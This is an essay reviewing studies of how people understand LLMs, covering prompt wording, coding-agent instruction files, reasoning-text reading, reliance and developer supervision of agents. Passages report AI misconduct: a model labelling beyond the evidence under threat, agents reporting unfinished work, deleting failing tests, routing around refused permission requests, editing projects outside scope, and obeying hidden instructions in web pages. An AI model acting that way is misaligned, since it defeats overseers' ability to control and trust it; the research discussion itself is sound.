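The wording of a prompt can change how much computation a model does. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning tokens on the same tasks when its context included an automatically written instruction file. Belotti and colleagues are therefore wrong about current reasoning models when they explain their result by saying that every query sets off a fixed computation, which leaves the model no effort to adjust, though a promise of 50 cents doesn't seem to change the amount of computation in a useful way.

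At the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of tone for *Prompting Science Report 1*, using 198 very hard science questions. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". The wording sometimes made a large difference on individual questions. GPT-4o did 61 points better with one wording on one question, and 63 points better with the other wording on another.

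Across all the questions, these differences nearly cancelled out. The share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right in most runs was about 6 percentage points higher when the prompt said "please". For GPT-4o, the share was 4 points lower, which could be due to chance. Under stricter standards, such as getting a question right in at least 90 of 100 runs, neither model showed a reliable difference.

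This pattern could explain why such advice spreads. A developer who adds "please" to a failing prompt may see it succeed and tell colleagues. Whether the word helped or the result was ordinary variation between runs, it tells her very little about the next question. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer had a more dependable effect. When Meincke and colleagues did this, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points.

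Emotional appeals also have little effect. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that adding human-written encouragement raised accuracy by 2.2%, while adding angry wording changed it by 0.1%.

Threats can do harm. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three recent models short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names, and told the models to label only what the text supported. One text read "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". This doesn't indicate her job, so the right label for occupation is "cannot determine". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose this label every time. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases.

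The researchers then added a warning that experts would check the labels and that "annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project". Luna's rate of unsupported occupations rose to 25.7%. A bonus for every specific label raised it to 29.3%, though the model was arguably doing what the prompt rewarded. The other two models' rates hardly changed. Since about 98% of Luna's unsupported labels were true of the celebrity, a developer who checked the labels against an encyclopedia would have concluded that the warning had worked.

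Telling the model about the actual problem did help. One sentence saying that the person might share a name with a public figure, but was not that figure, reduced Luna's unsupported labels for occupation, age and country to zero. But it also made Luna worse at labelling gender when the text stated it, with accuracy falling from 85.9% to 77.7%.

### Is more context always better?

O'Brien and colleagues' catalogue includes a "monotonicity belief", a name they took from research on older tools that generate programs. It is the belief that giving the tool more information always improves the result. This is a fair rule of thumb with a human colleague.

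Instruction files for coding agents are a good place to look for developers' beliefs about language models. A developer puts a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project, and the agent's software adds the text to the context window. *Cortex* (2026) says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the project's CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Over 60,000 public projects have such files. They typically describe the project's structure, its coding conventions and the commands for building and testing it. *Agent READMEs* (2025) points out that this saves developers from repeating the same rules in each session. The files tend to grow by small additions.

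Having an instruction file doesn't prove that a developer holds the monotonicity belief, because the companies that make the agents recommend these files and several agents have a command that writes one automatically. Whatever the motive, the developer expects the file to help.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with four pairings of agent and model, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent had to fix a bug or add a feature, and automated tests checked whether it had succeeded. Files that the agents wrote themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the lesser-known ones, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. The changes in success rate were not statistically significant, but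 the cost increases from the agents' own files were.

The agents hadn't ignored the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents given a file also ran more tests and read more of the project. This extra work cost money and rarely turned a failure into a success. Project overviews, which the companies recommend including, didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

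*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found savings instead. OpenAI's Codex agent redid 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without the file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The study didn't test whether the code was correct, and no change was longer than 100 lines. Knowing where things are may save a larger share of the work on a small job.

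*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, three times each, under three conditions. The agent had no context file, the full file in every session, or a set of pages it could open when needed. For two of the projects, these pages contained about 10 and 18 times as many words as the file.

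| Tasks passed | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was significant, but Khatri estimates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The study's near misses are more informative. One agent built an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug, and another chose the wrong design for renewing a login. In such cases the agent had the facts it needed but used them incorrectly, so a longer file wouldn't have helped.

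One piece of context did seem useful. A project's instruction file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes, which the agent could hardly have learned without running them. Claude Code started the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it.

The opposite of the monotonicity belief also lacks good support. Some practitioners advise keeping a CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no controlled comparison had validated such advice. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 sessions in which file length, the order of the contents and even conflicting instructions had no significant effect on how well agents followed instructions. It also cites a study in which randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people had selected.

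Added instructions can still make a model perform worse when they compete with those already there. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) tested "skills", which are instruction files for a single job that developers often download from one another. With one skill loaded, seven models followed its rules 93% to 99% of the time. Adding a second skill for the same job lowered this to 61% or 62%. The models tended to follow one file and ignore the other, even where the rules were compatible, and telling them which file had priority didn't make them follow the ignored one. The main cause was the worked example in each file. Given a single merged file with one correct example, the models followed 96% to 99% of the compatible rules.

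A developer with the program belief would expect two compatible sets of rules to both take effect, as two settings in a configuration file do. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* reports that the companies' own guides call instruction files advisory, but the files can't show how many developers understand this. A developer who writes "never touch the production database" may think the line will stop the agent, or may have already withheld the database password and only want to save the agent some failed attempts. A researcher would have to check each agent's permissions to tell these cases apart.

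## Experiments that test beliefs or change them

Researchers who study prompts and instruction files have to guess what the writers believed. Experimenters can instead ask people to predict what a model will do and check their predictions, or try to change a belief and see whether behaviour changes too. Researchers have mostly run both kinds of experiment with members of the public recruited online, so any conclusions about developers are inferences.

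### Following a model's reasoning

Someone who holds the reasoner belief should expect to be able to see from a model's reasoning text which step led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 grade-school maths problems, and they then split the reasoning texts into sentences.

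To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, left everything else in place, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They repeated this for each earlier sentence except the one just before, because the model would have rewritten that one if it were deleted. Another model rated how similar the old and new versions were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They set the temperature to zero and used the same dedicated hardware throughout, which should rule out most of the variation that Thinking Machines found on shared servers.

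One problem has James running three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and asks how far he runs in a week. Partway through its reasoning, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would have changed this one:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including that "each sprint is 60 m"
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
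- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

They also got a hint that, without the crucial sentence, the model would have written "So first, maybe I should find..." The answer is C. It probably matters because stating a plan to go step by step makes the model more likely to list the components one at a time. Most readers would be tempted by B because it contains the fact, but deleting B doesn't remove the fact from the model's context, which still includes the original problem.

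The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered 50 of these questions, which took about an hour, and high scorers earned a bonus. The average score was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best was 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better on it.

Experience with AI didn't help. The 68 participants who already knew about reasoning text averaged 29%, and the 12 who didn't averaged 30%. Frequent users of AI tools did no better than people who rarely used them. Twelve is a small group, though. Having seen reasoning text is also different from knowing how a model produces it, so an engineer who works on these models might do better.

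On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. That answer was right 10 times, or 40%. The figure in the paper's abstract is 42%, which must be a mistake, because 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Guessing would have got about six right, so the 40% could be partly luck.

Levy and colleagues call the failure universal, but their average combines participants' scores of 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that participants had a theory of how the text worked that led them to the wrong sentences, and weren't just guessing.

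The deletions also don't show how strongly one sentence depends on another. The models ran at temperature zero, so when two continuations were almost equally likely, deleting nearly anything could have changed which one the model wrote. In a problem about buying glasses, the model worked out the total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This depended on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that opening, the model went straight to its conclusion. Those words may make a model much more likely to question its answer, or deleting them may only have lowered the probability from 51% to 49%. Running each version many times at a normal temperature would show which.

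Reasoning text can still be useful for monitoring despite failures on this test. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing software test so that the rest pass, a supervisor can stop it without knowing which earlier sentence led to that plan. This requires the plan to appear in the text, and the experiment didn't test whether plans appear there. The problems were also so easy that both models solved all of them, so the written steps may have mattered less than they would in harder work.

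The result matters more to someone who reads back through the text to find out why a model went wrong. She is likely to blame the wrong sentence, as participants did on most of the questions. If she can run the model, she can use Levy and colleagues' method of deleting the suspect sentence and seeing what changes.

### Generalising from one answer

Most people decide what a model can do by trying it a few times. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines what people conclude from such trials. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task.

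For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their beliefs about the model at all. For instance, a correct answer about a sitcom wouldn't be expected to change anyone's mind about whether the model can do arithmetic. When people did generalise, they seemed to do it much as they would with a person, where success at college physics is good evidence of being able to do school maths. This fits the reasoner belief better than the lookup belief, since a store of texts might easily contain the physics answer but not the maths one.

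Language models don't reliably have human patterns of ability, so this habit can make a better model worse to rely on. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic and calculus. To add some invented numbers, suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and the more advanced multivariable calculus. Her old model can do only arithmetic. She quickly discovers this and gives it only those 100 questions, which it answers correctly. Her new model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. She sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do the easier calculus too, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

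Say each right answer is worth one point, and she loses points for each mistake because she doesn't notice it.

| Points lost per mistake | Total with old model | Total with new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | −700 |

The new model is at least as good as the old one on every question, but it is worse for this user when mistakes carry a large penalty, because it gave her a false impression of what it could do. If a mistake loses nine points, she should rely on a model only when she is at least 90% sure it's right.

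Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, it scored lowest, at 0.379, below much smaller models such as Alpaca, which scored 0.392.

This reversal is very small. GPT-4 was still the best of the eight when mistakes counted nine times as much. When they counted 99 times as much, the score depended almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the results imply that people would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them. The researchers also relied on predictions of what people would believe, which came from BERT, a small language model they trained on the survey answers. Nobody in the study actually chose whether to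 rely on a model. All eight models are now badly out of date, so their ranking is only of historical interest, but the argument behind it still holds for any model with an uneven set of abilities.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested a related idea with real choices in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people find the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of a human's performance, so they made some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and people.

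In another experiment, participants chose a human or an AI to solve each of 60 problems, marked blue or green, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the blue problems right and 23% of the green ones. The AI got 66% of each colour right. The participants then made a final choice of humans or the AI for 10 more problems of each colour. Using humans for blue and the AI for green would get 14.4 problems right on average, while using the AI for everything would get 13.2.

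One group of 59 people worked with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. The other 58 saw the same performance from something the experimenters called a "black box". In the first group, 34% ended up using the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the second. Only 55% of the first group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the second. The groups were small, and the difference in best choices only just reached statistical significance. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that how people picture a system can change what they delegate to it, even after they've watched it succeed or fail 60 times.

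The same habit can make people give up on a system too soon. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. If someone asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, one useless answer might explain where in the car to put the seat, and a stranger one might recommend baby food. Other parents had rated the answers in each such pair as equally useless, but people who saw the stranger kind were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%). Dreyfuss and Raux think these people read too much into mistakes that no human would make. That may be right, but recommending baby food to someone who asked about car seats could also be a sign of a more serious fault, and it would be reasonable to suspect one.

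People also misjudge what a model will choose when there is no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make choices about gambling, waiting for money and sharing it, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen themselves. Those with more experience of generative AI predicted no better. The researchers had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first, so its choices may differ from those of a chatbot that explains its answers.

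They add a theoretical argument that improving an AI can harm people who misjudge it this way. Suppose the AI's choices differ from what a user wants by 2.1 units, but she believes the gap is half that. The harm is the square of the gap, so she expects a harm of 1.10 from delegating. She has no time to study the matter, and making a default choice herself causes an average harm of 1, so she takes the default. Then the developer reduces the gap to 1.9. She now expects a harm of 0.90 from delegating, so she lets the AI decide, and the harm rises from an average of 1 to 3.61.

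### What an explanation conveys

A model's probabilities contain some information about whether its answer is right, but users usually see only the answer and an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches users. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

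The two can be compared using a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for someone tossing a coin.

| Model and type of question | AUC of model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
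| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but this finding is less certain because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so someone who had learned from everyday use that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident. That expectation can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on how optimistic a reader is overall.

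Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them judge which answers were correct. In another experiment, AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a single line such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." That difference is too small to mean much, but a hundred words of explanation should have helped if they contained useful evidence. The chatbot users in Brachman's study also relied on length as a cue.

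People did respond sensibly to words like "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues simulated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses where it had happened to match, and readers' estimates were better on both measures. Because the simulation reused answers they already had, it doesn't show how people would respond to a product whose wording always matched its confidence.

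Even if a model says honestly when it is unsure, its confidence only partly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of models' own confidence at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It estimates that a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce this to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but would also withhold over half of its correct ones.

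The participants in these experiments had little besides the text to judge by. They estimated the chance that the model's answer to a multiple-choice question was right, then gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A developer who receives a piece of code can run it, but if she asks why the code is safe and decides by how good the explanation sounds, she is relying on the text as these participants did.

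### Machines, tools and companions

People brought their own beliefs to all of these experiments except the one with the "black box". In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, the source of the earlier quiz question about how LLMs generate text, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video.

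Chen and colleagues' earlier report, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, gives some of the videos' wording. The machine video explained that LLMs "simply predict what word comes next". The tool video covered uses such as summarising text and gave tips. The companion video said that talking to an LLM is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

Participants had to stay on each screen until its part of the video had ended, and then report one thing they had learned. After the survey, they were shown four capacities and had to pick the two they had been asked about. The researchers excluded people who failed this check or rushed through the questions. They didn't exclude anyone for misunderstanding the video, so the machine group may include people who didn't understand next-word prediction.

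Participants rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all) to 7. The group that watched the companion video averaged 2.76, and the others averaged 2.40. The video raised ratings by about half a point for both thinking, such as reasoning and remembering, and feelings. It did not change ratings of bodily states such as hunger.

The machine video hardly changed these ratings. In the earlier report, which averages them differently, people who learned about next-word prediction gave 2.80 and people who watched nothing gave 2.89, a difference that chance could easily explain. So five minutes of teaching people about next-word prediction did little to convince them that language models are just autocomplete. The viewers may have seen no conflict between predicting words and reasoning, which would put them closer to Lindsey and colleagues' findings than to the "just autocomplete"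 view.

The companion group credited LLMs with more of a mind than the tool group did, but didn't trust them more. It rated its trust in LLM outputs at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for the tool group. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish between attributing experience to a system, such as emotions or consciousness, and attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. Earlier studies had given some support to a link between seeing a system as human-like and trusting it, but the two kinds of attribution needn't affect trust in the same way. For example, a person can believe that a friend cares about her without trusting his advice on tax law. The companion video increased both kinds of attribution, so Chen and colleagues' experiment can't separate their effects.

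Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new group of 604 people and also measured their behavior. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. In one, participants read that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that diving there "has been completely banned".

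The videos made no clear difference to how often people went along with Theta overall, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. But the machine group reacted more strongly to contradictions. They accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants, and accepted the consistent ones slightly more often than average. They became more selective without becoming more suspicious of everything, as one would hope from a lesson about mechanism. The effect is modest, though, and wouldn't protect anyone from an answer that is wrong but consistent.

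Other attempts to change beliefs have had mixed results. Stone (2025), in the conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, reports that 529 people ascribed the same mental capacities to LLMs whether a news story described the technology in human or computational terms. A sentence or two in an article may be too weak to change beliefs, since the videos lasted minutes and dealt with nothing else. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes a study by MIT researchers in which people who had been told that a chatbot was benevolent found it more trustworthy and effective than people told that it was neutral or manipulative. That message was about the chatbot's motives, and people could believe it without knowing how the software worked.

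### Does knowing more make people more careful?

The videos made people more positive and confident in some respects, though one might hope that learning how AI works would make them less excited and more cautious. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48). They were also more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70), although the advice on this was in the tool video. Taken together, people who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings of what LLMs are capable of.

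The viewers' new confidence looks like overconfidence, but some of it may have been justified, because Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the viewers had become better at using LLMs. The machine video also made people more alert to contradictions. A short lesson can apparently increase both enthusiasm and care, so neither should be used to measure the other. The viewers had little technical knowledge, and a developer who already knows about next-word prediction might get nothing from the video.

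Experience was a poor substitute for knowledge in these studies. It didn't help people find the sentence that mattered in a reasoning text or predict GPT-4o's choices. It may not change general attitudes much either. In April 2023, when many had never used a chatbot, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some people chat briefly with one based on GPT-3.5. They put the result in their title, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments about AI*. Longer use might teach people more, but they would mainly see the cases they happened to try, and would still have to generalise from them.

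None of these experiments taught developers how a model works and then measured what they checked or deployed. Chen and colleagues came closest to teaching this, since they explained next-word prediction before measuring reliance, but they excluded people with a background in computing. Dreyfuss and Raux measured delegation, but calling a system a black box only removes a reason to expect human strengths and weaknesses from it, without explaining how it works.

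The program belief would be a good one to start with, because an experimenter can disprove it in a few minutes. Half of a group of developers could run one prompt 20 times and compare the resulting programs, while the other half spent the same time on something unrelated. Everyone would then build the same small product with the same model. The researchers could count how many times each developer tested a prompt before accepting it, and record whether the developer put an important limit in code or only in the instructions. Before the building began, they would also need to ask both groups to predict how much the model's output would vary. Otherwise, if the two groups behaved the same way, the researchers couldn't tell whether the belief doesn't affect behaviour or the lesson hadn't changed the belief.

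## How developers supervise coding agents

Developers who use a coding agent must repeatedly decide how much to rely on it. They choose what it may do without asking, answer its permission prompts (requests to approve an action, such as running a command or deleting a file), and decide how closely to check the finished work. If their beliefs about how the agent works affect how they supervise it, those beliefs should affect these decisions.

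### What developers say they understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 practitioners on the same topics. Of those surveyed, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave, 24.3% said they partly did, and only 0.9% said they didn't. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described partial or no understanding.

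Salerno and colleagues advise against comparing the two groups directly, but the format probably explains some of the difference. Survey respondents can tick a box in a second, while interviewees have to explain what they understand and may notice gaps in their knowledge as they talk.

In the same survey, 62.6% said they had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 had this doubt despite claiming full understanding. These answers are compatible, because a person who understands agents well might know that they sometimes report work they haven't done. But some interviewees meant something quite narrow by understanding. One could follow the output and "only observable things". Another knew the basic principles of machine learning but not what the code editor was doing "under the hood". A developer can know about tokens and training without knowing which files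 an agent opens, when it asks for permission or where her code goes, since all of that depends on the product around the model.

Developers mostly learn how coding agents work by looking at what the agents have done. In the survey, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand, 67.0% said they check its reasoning text or logs, and 39.1% said they use another tool or agent to check it. So if a survey found that people who understand agents check them more, it would be hard to say whether the understanding caused the checking or resulted from it.

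The understanding developers gain from supervising agents is also often about the code. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer described reading the code after the agent had finished to keep a "mental model of how the code works". A developer can do this very well even if she has a poor understanding of the language model that wrote the code.

Many developers don't keep up with the agent's reasoning text. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip it or read less of it because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. One interviewee said that following it closely would make them more a "maintainer of AI" than a user. A developer who skips it may lose little insight into why the agent went wrong, since readers did badly when Levy and colleagues asked them which sentence depended on which. But the developer could still miss a plainly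 stated plan to do something harmful.

### Rules of thumb for permission prompts

Eight of the 115 respondents said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 to answer questions about it. Of these, 47.7% said they read the permission prompts carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Some look at only one part, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

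Their view has some support elsewhere in the survey, where 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. At least 24 people must therefore have said this without also saying that they read the prompts carefully.

Developers judge a command by rules of thumb about its scope, its risk, whether it fits the task, and how familiar the tool is. Few try to work out everything the command would do.

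| Rule of thumb | Share of the 107 who follow it |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing when the scope is clearly limited | 81.3% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain more privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less willing when the request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| More willing when they trust the tool or its vendor | 57.0% |

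Many also have absolute limits. For example, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights.

Most of this is good advice whatever a person believes about language models, but the rules can mislead. Read-only access can expose passwords, such as those in files that `.gitignore` lists, even though it changes nothing on the machine. Judging risk by the type of command can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever is in the script.

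Familiarity is the supervision rule most likely to depend on a theory of how agents work. About a third of respondents (31.8%) supervise an agent less once it has proved reliable. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then saw that the requests were similar and "stopped caring". This makes sense for an ordinary program, since a backup script that has worked 50 times will probably work again. But an agent's choices depend on everything in its context, so 50 good actions on one task are weaker evidence about the next. A developer who believes an agent works like an ordinary program would therefore find a good record more reassuring than it is. There are other possible explanations, because the interviewee may simply have been bored, and people also supervise a new colleague less once that colleague has proved reliable. Salerno and colleagues didn't ask people why they expected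 an agent to repeat itself.

Checking that a request fits the task helps only if what the developer thinks she has permitted matches what the software allows. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee felt that it had ignored the refusals. In many products, refusing a request blocks only that action, so the agent can still pursue the same goal in another way. A developer who thinks she has forbidden the goal may stop watching too early.

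### What experienced developers accept as proof

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They wanted heavy users of agents who were likely to understand the agents' limits, and they dropped one candidate after opening questions about how that person understood and used agents. Ignorance is therefore a less likely explanation for any shortcuts the remaining developers took. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

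The developers supervised agents in four ways. Before starting, they set limits and wrote standing instructions. They then planned the work with the agent, often breaking it into small pieces. Some watched while it ran, and nearly all reviewed the result. They put most of their effort into planning and reviewing. They rarely watched an agent work, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest was because the tasks were small and finished quickly.

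Some developers explained their methods by describing how they thought LLMs work. One had learned not to go "completely hands-off" because LLMs have short-term memory, so an agent would make a technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later. This is a fairly good folk theory, given the limits of the context window. It led the developer to settle each document in turn, from requirements to a full implementation plan, before the agent writes any code. Another developer thought that agents hallucinate more as a session gets longer, and so treated a long session as a warning sign.

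The first developer also hoped that the finished plan would contain tasks that the LLM "can blindly follow and get the right output". This developer wrote things down because of an accurate idea about memory, but something close to the program belief made the plan seem safer than it was.

Several others also relied on the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers took when reviewing an agent's work. One was to assume that the agent had followed its plan, which is much easier than reading the code. The developers also glanced over summaries and changed files for signs of trouble, and they tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said that every line of the code "looked legit".

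Passing tests don't prove that an agent's code is correct, though treating them as proof was the most tempting shortcut. Suppose a developer asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order, and the agent writes `list(set(items))`, which doesn't reliably keep the order. The agent also writes a test that checks that `[1, 1, 2, 3]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. The code passes in the usual version of Python because small whole numbers happen to come out of a set in numerical order, but it would fail a test with `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. An agent that overlooks "keep the order" when writing the code may well overlook it when writing the test, so the test is not an independent check.

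Several of the developers knew that tests are only as reliable as the person or agent that writes them. One argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then treat the code as a black box. Others looked for a second opinion. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. However, two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistake.

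Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these habits to the volume of agent output, not to laziness. Agents produce more than anyone can read, so developers settle for checks that are good enough and adjust them to the stakes. One participant read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. These accounts come from a small group, mostly at one company, and participants may describe their reviewing as more orderly than it is. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that developers can have trouble telling correct from incorrect AI output and still feel confident in their judgments.

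### Careful with code, less careful with commands

If developers are careful because they know a model produces likely text that may be wrong, they should be as wary of the commands it proposes as of the code it writes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about both.

About half of respondents (105 of 202) said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents generate. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of respondents who often approve an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

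Developers may supervise code and commands differently because they can see changes to code marked on the screen and return to them later. To answer a permission prompt, they have to stop and predict the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet and may leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent that reads a web page or a file can come across hidden instructions that steer what it does next. Respondents who inspect marked-up changes were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Only 20% of all respondents keep or audit a log of what their agents do.

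Wu and colleagues also asked whether people knew of security or privacy incidents, or worrying practices, involving agents. Of the 147 who did, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who said they did not. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who worked on safety-critical systems were also less careful with permissions than others, for six of the seven types of action.

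People who were more aware of the risks were less careful about what they approved. This doesn't show that learning about risks makes people careless, because someone who approves things freely is likely to see more go wrong, so the carelessness may have come first. Concern about risk did go with some good habits, such as removing private details from prompts. But if awareness of danger made people much more careful about approvals, that should have shown up here.

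Wu and colleagues didn't ask respondents how they think models work, and someone who knows about many incidents could still believe that an agent obeys every instruction. Respondents rated how much autonomy they give agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Consistent differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Beliefs about agents could account for some of the differences between people, but so could temperament, employers' rules or the default settings of different products.

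The people who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more permission prompts without reading them closely, and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

### What usage records show

These figures are all self-reported. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code usage data to compare new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

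Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and intervening. That's plausible, but someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent at the next prompt. Some of the rise would therefore happen even if experienced users weren't watching more closely. Also, the users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it.

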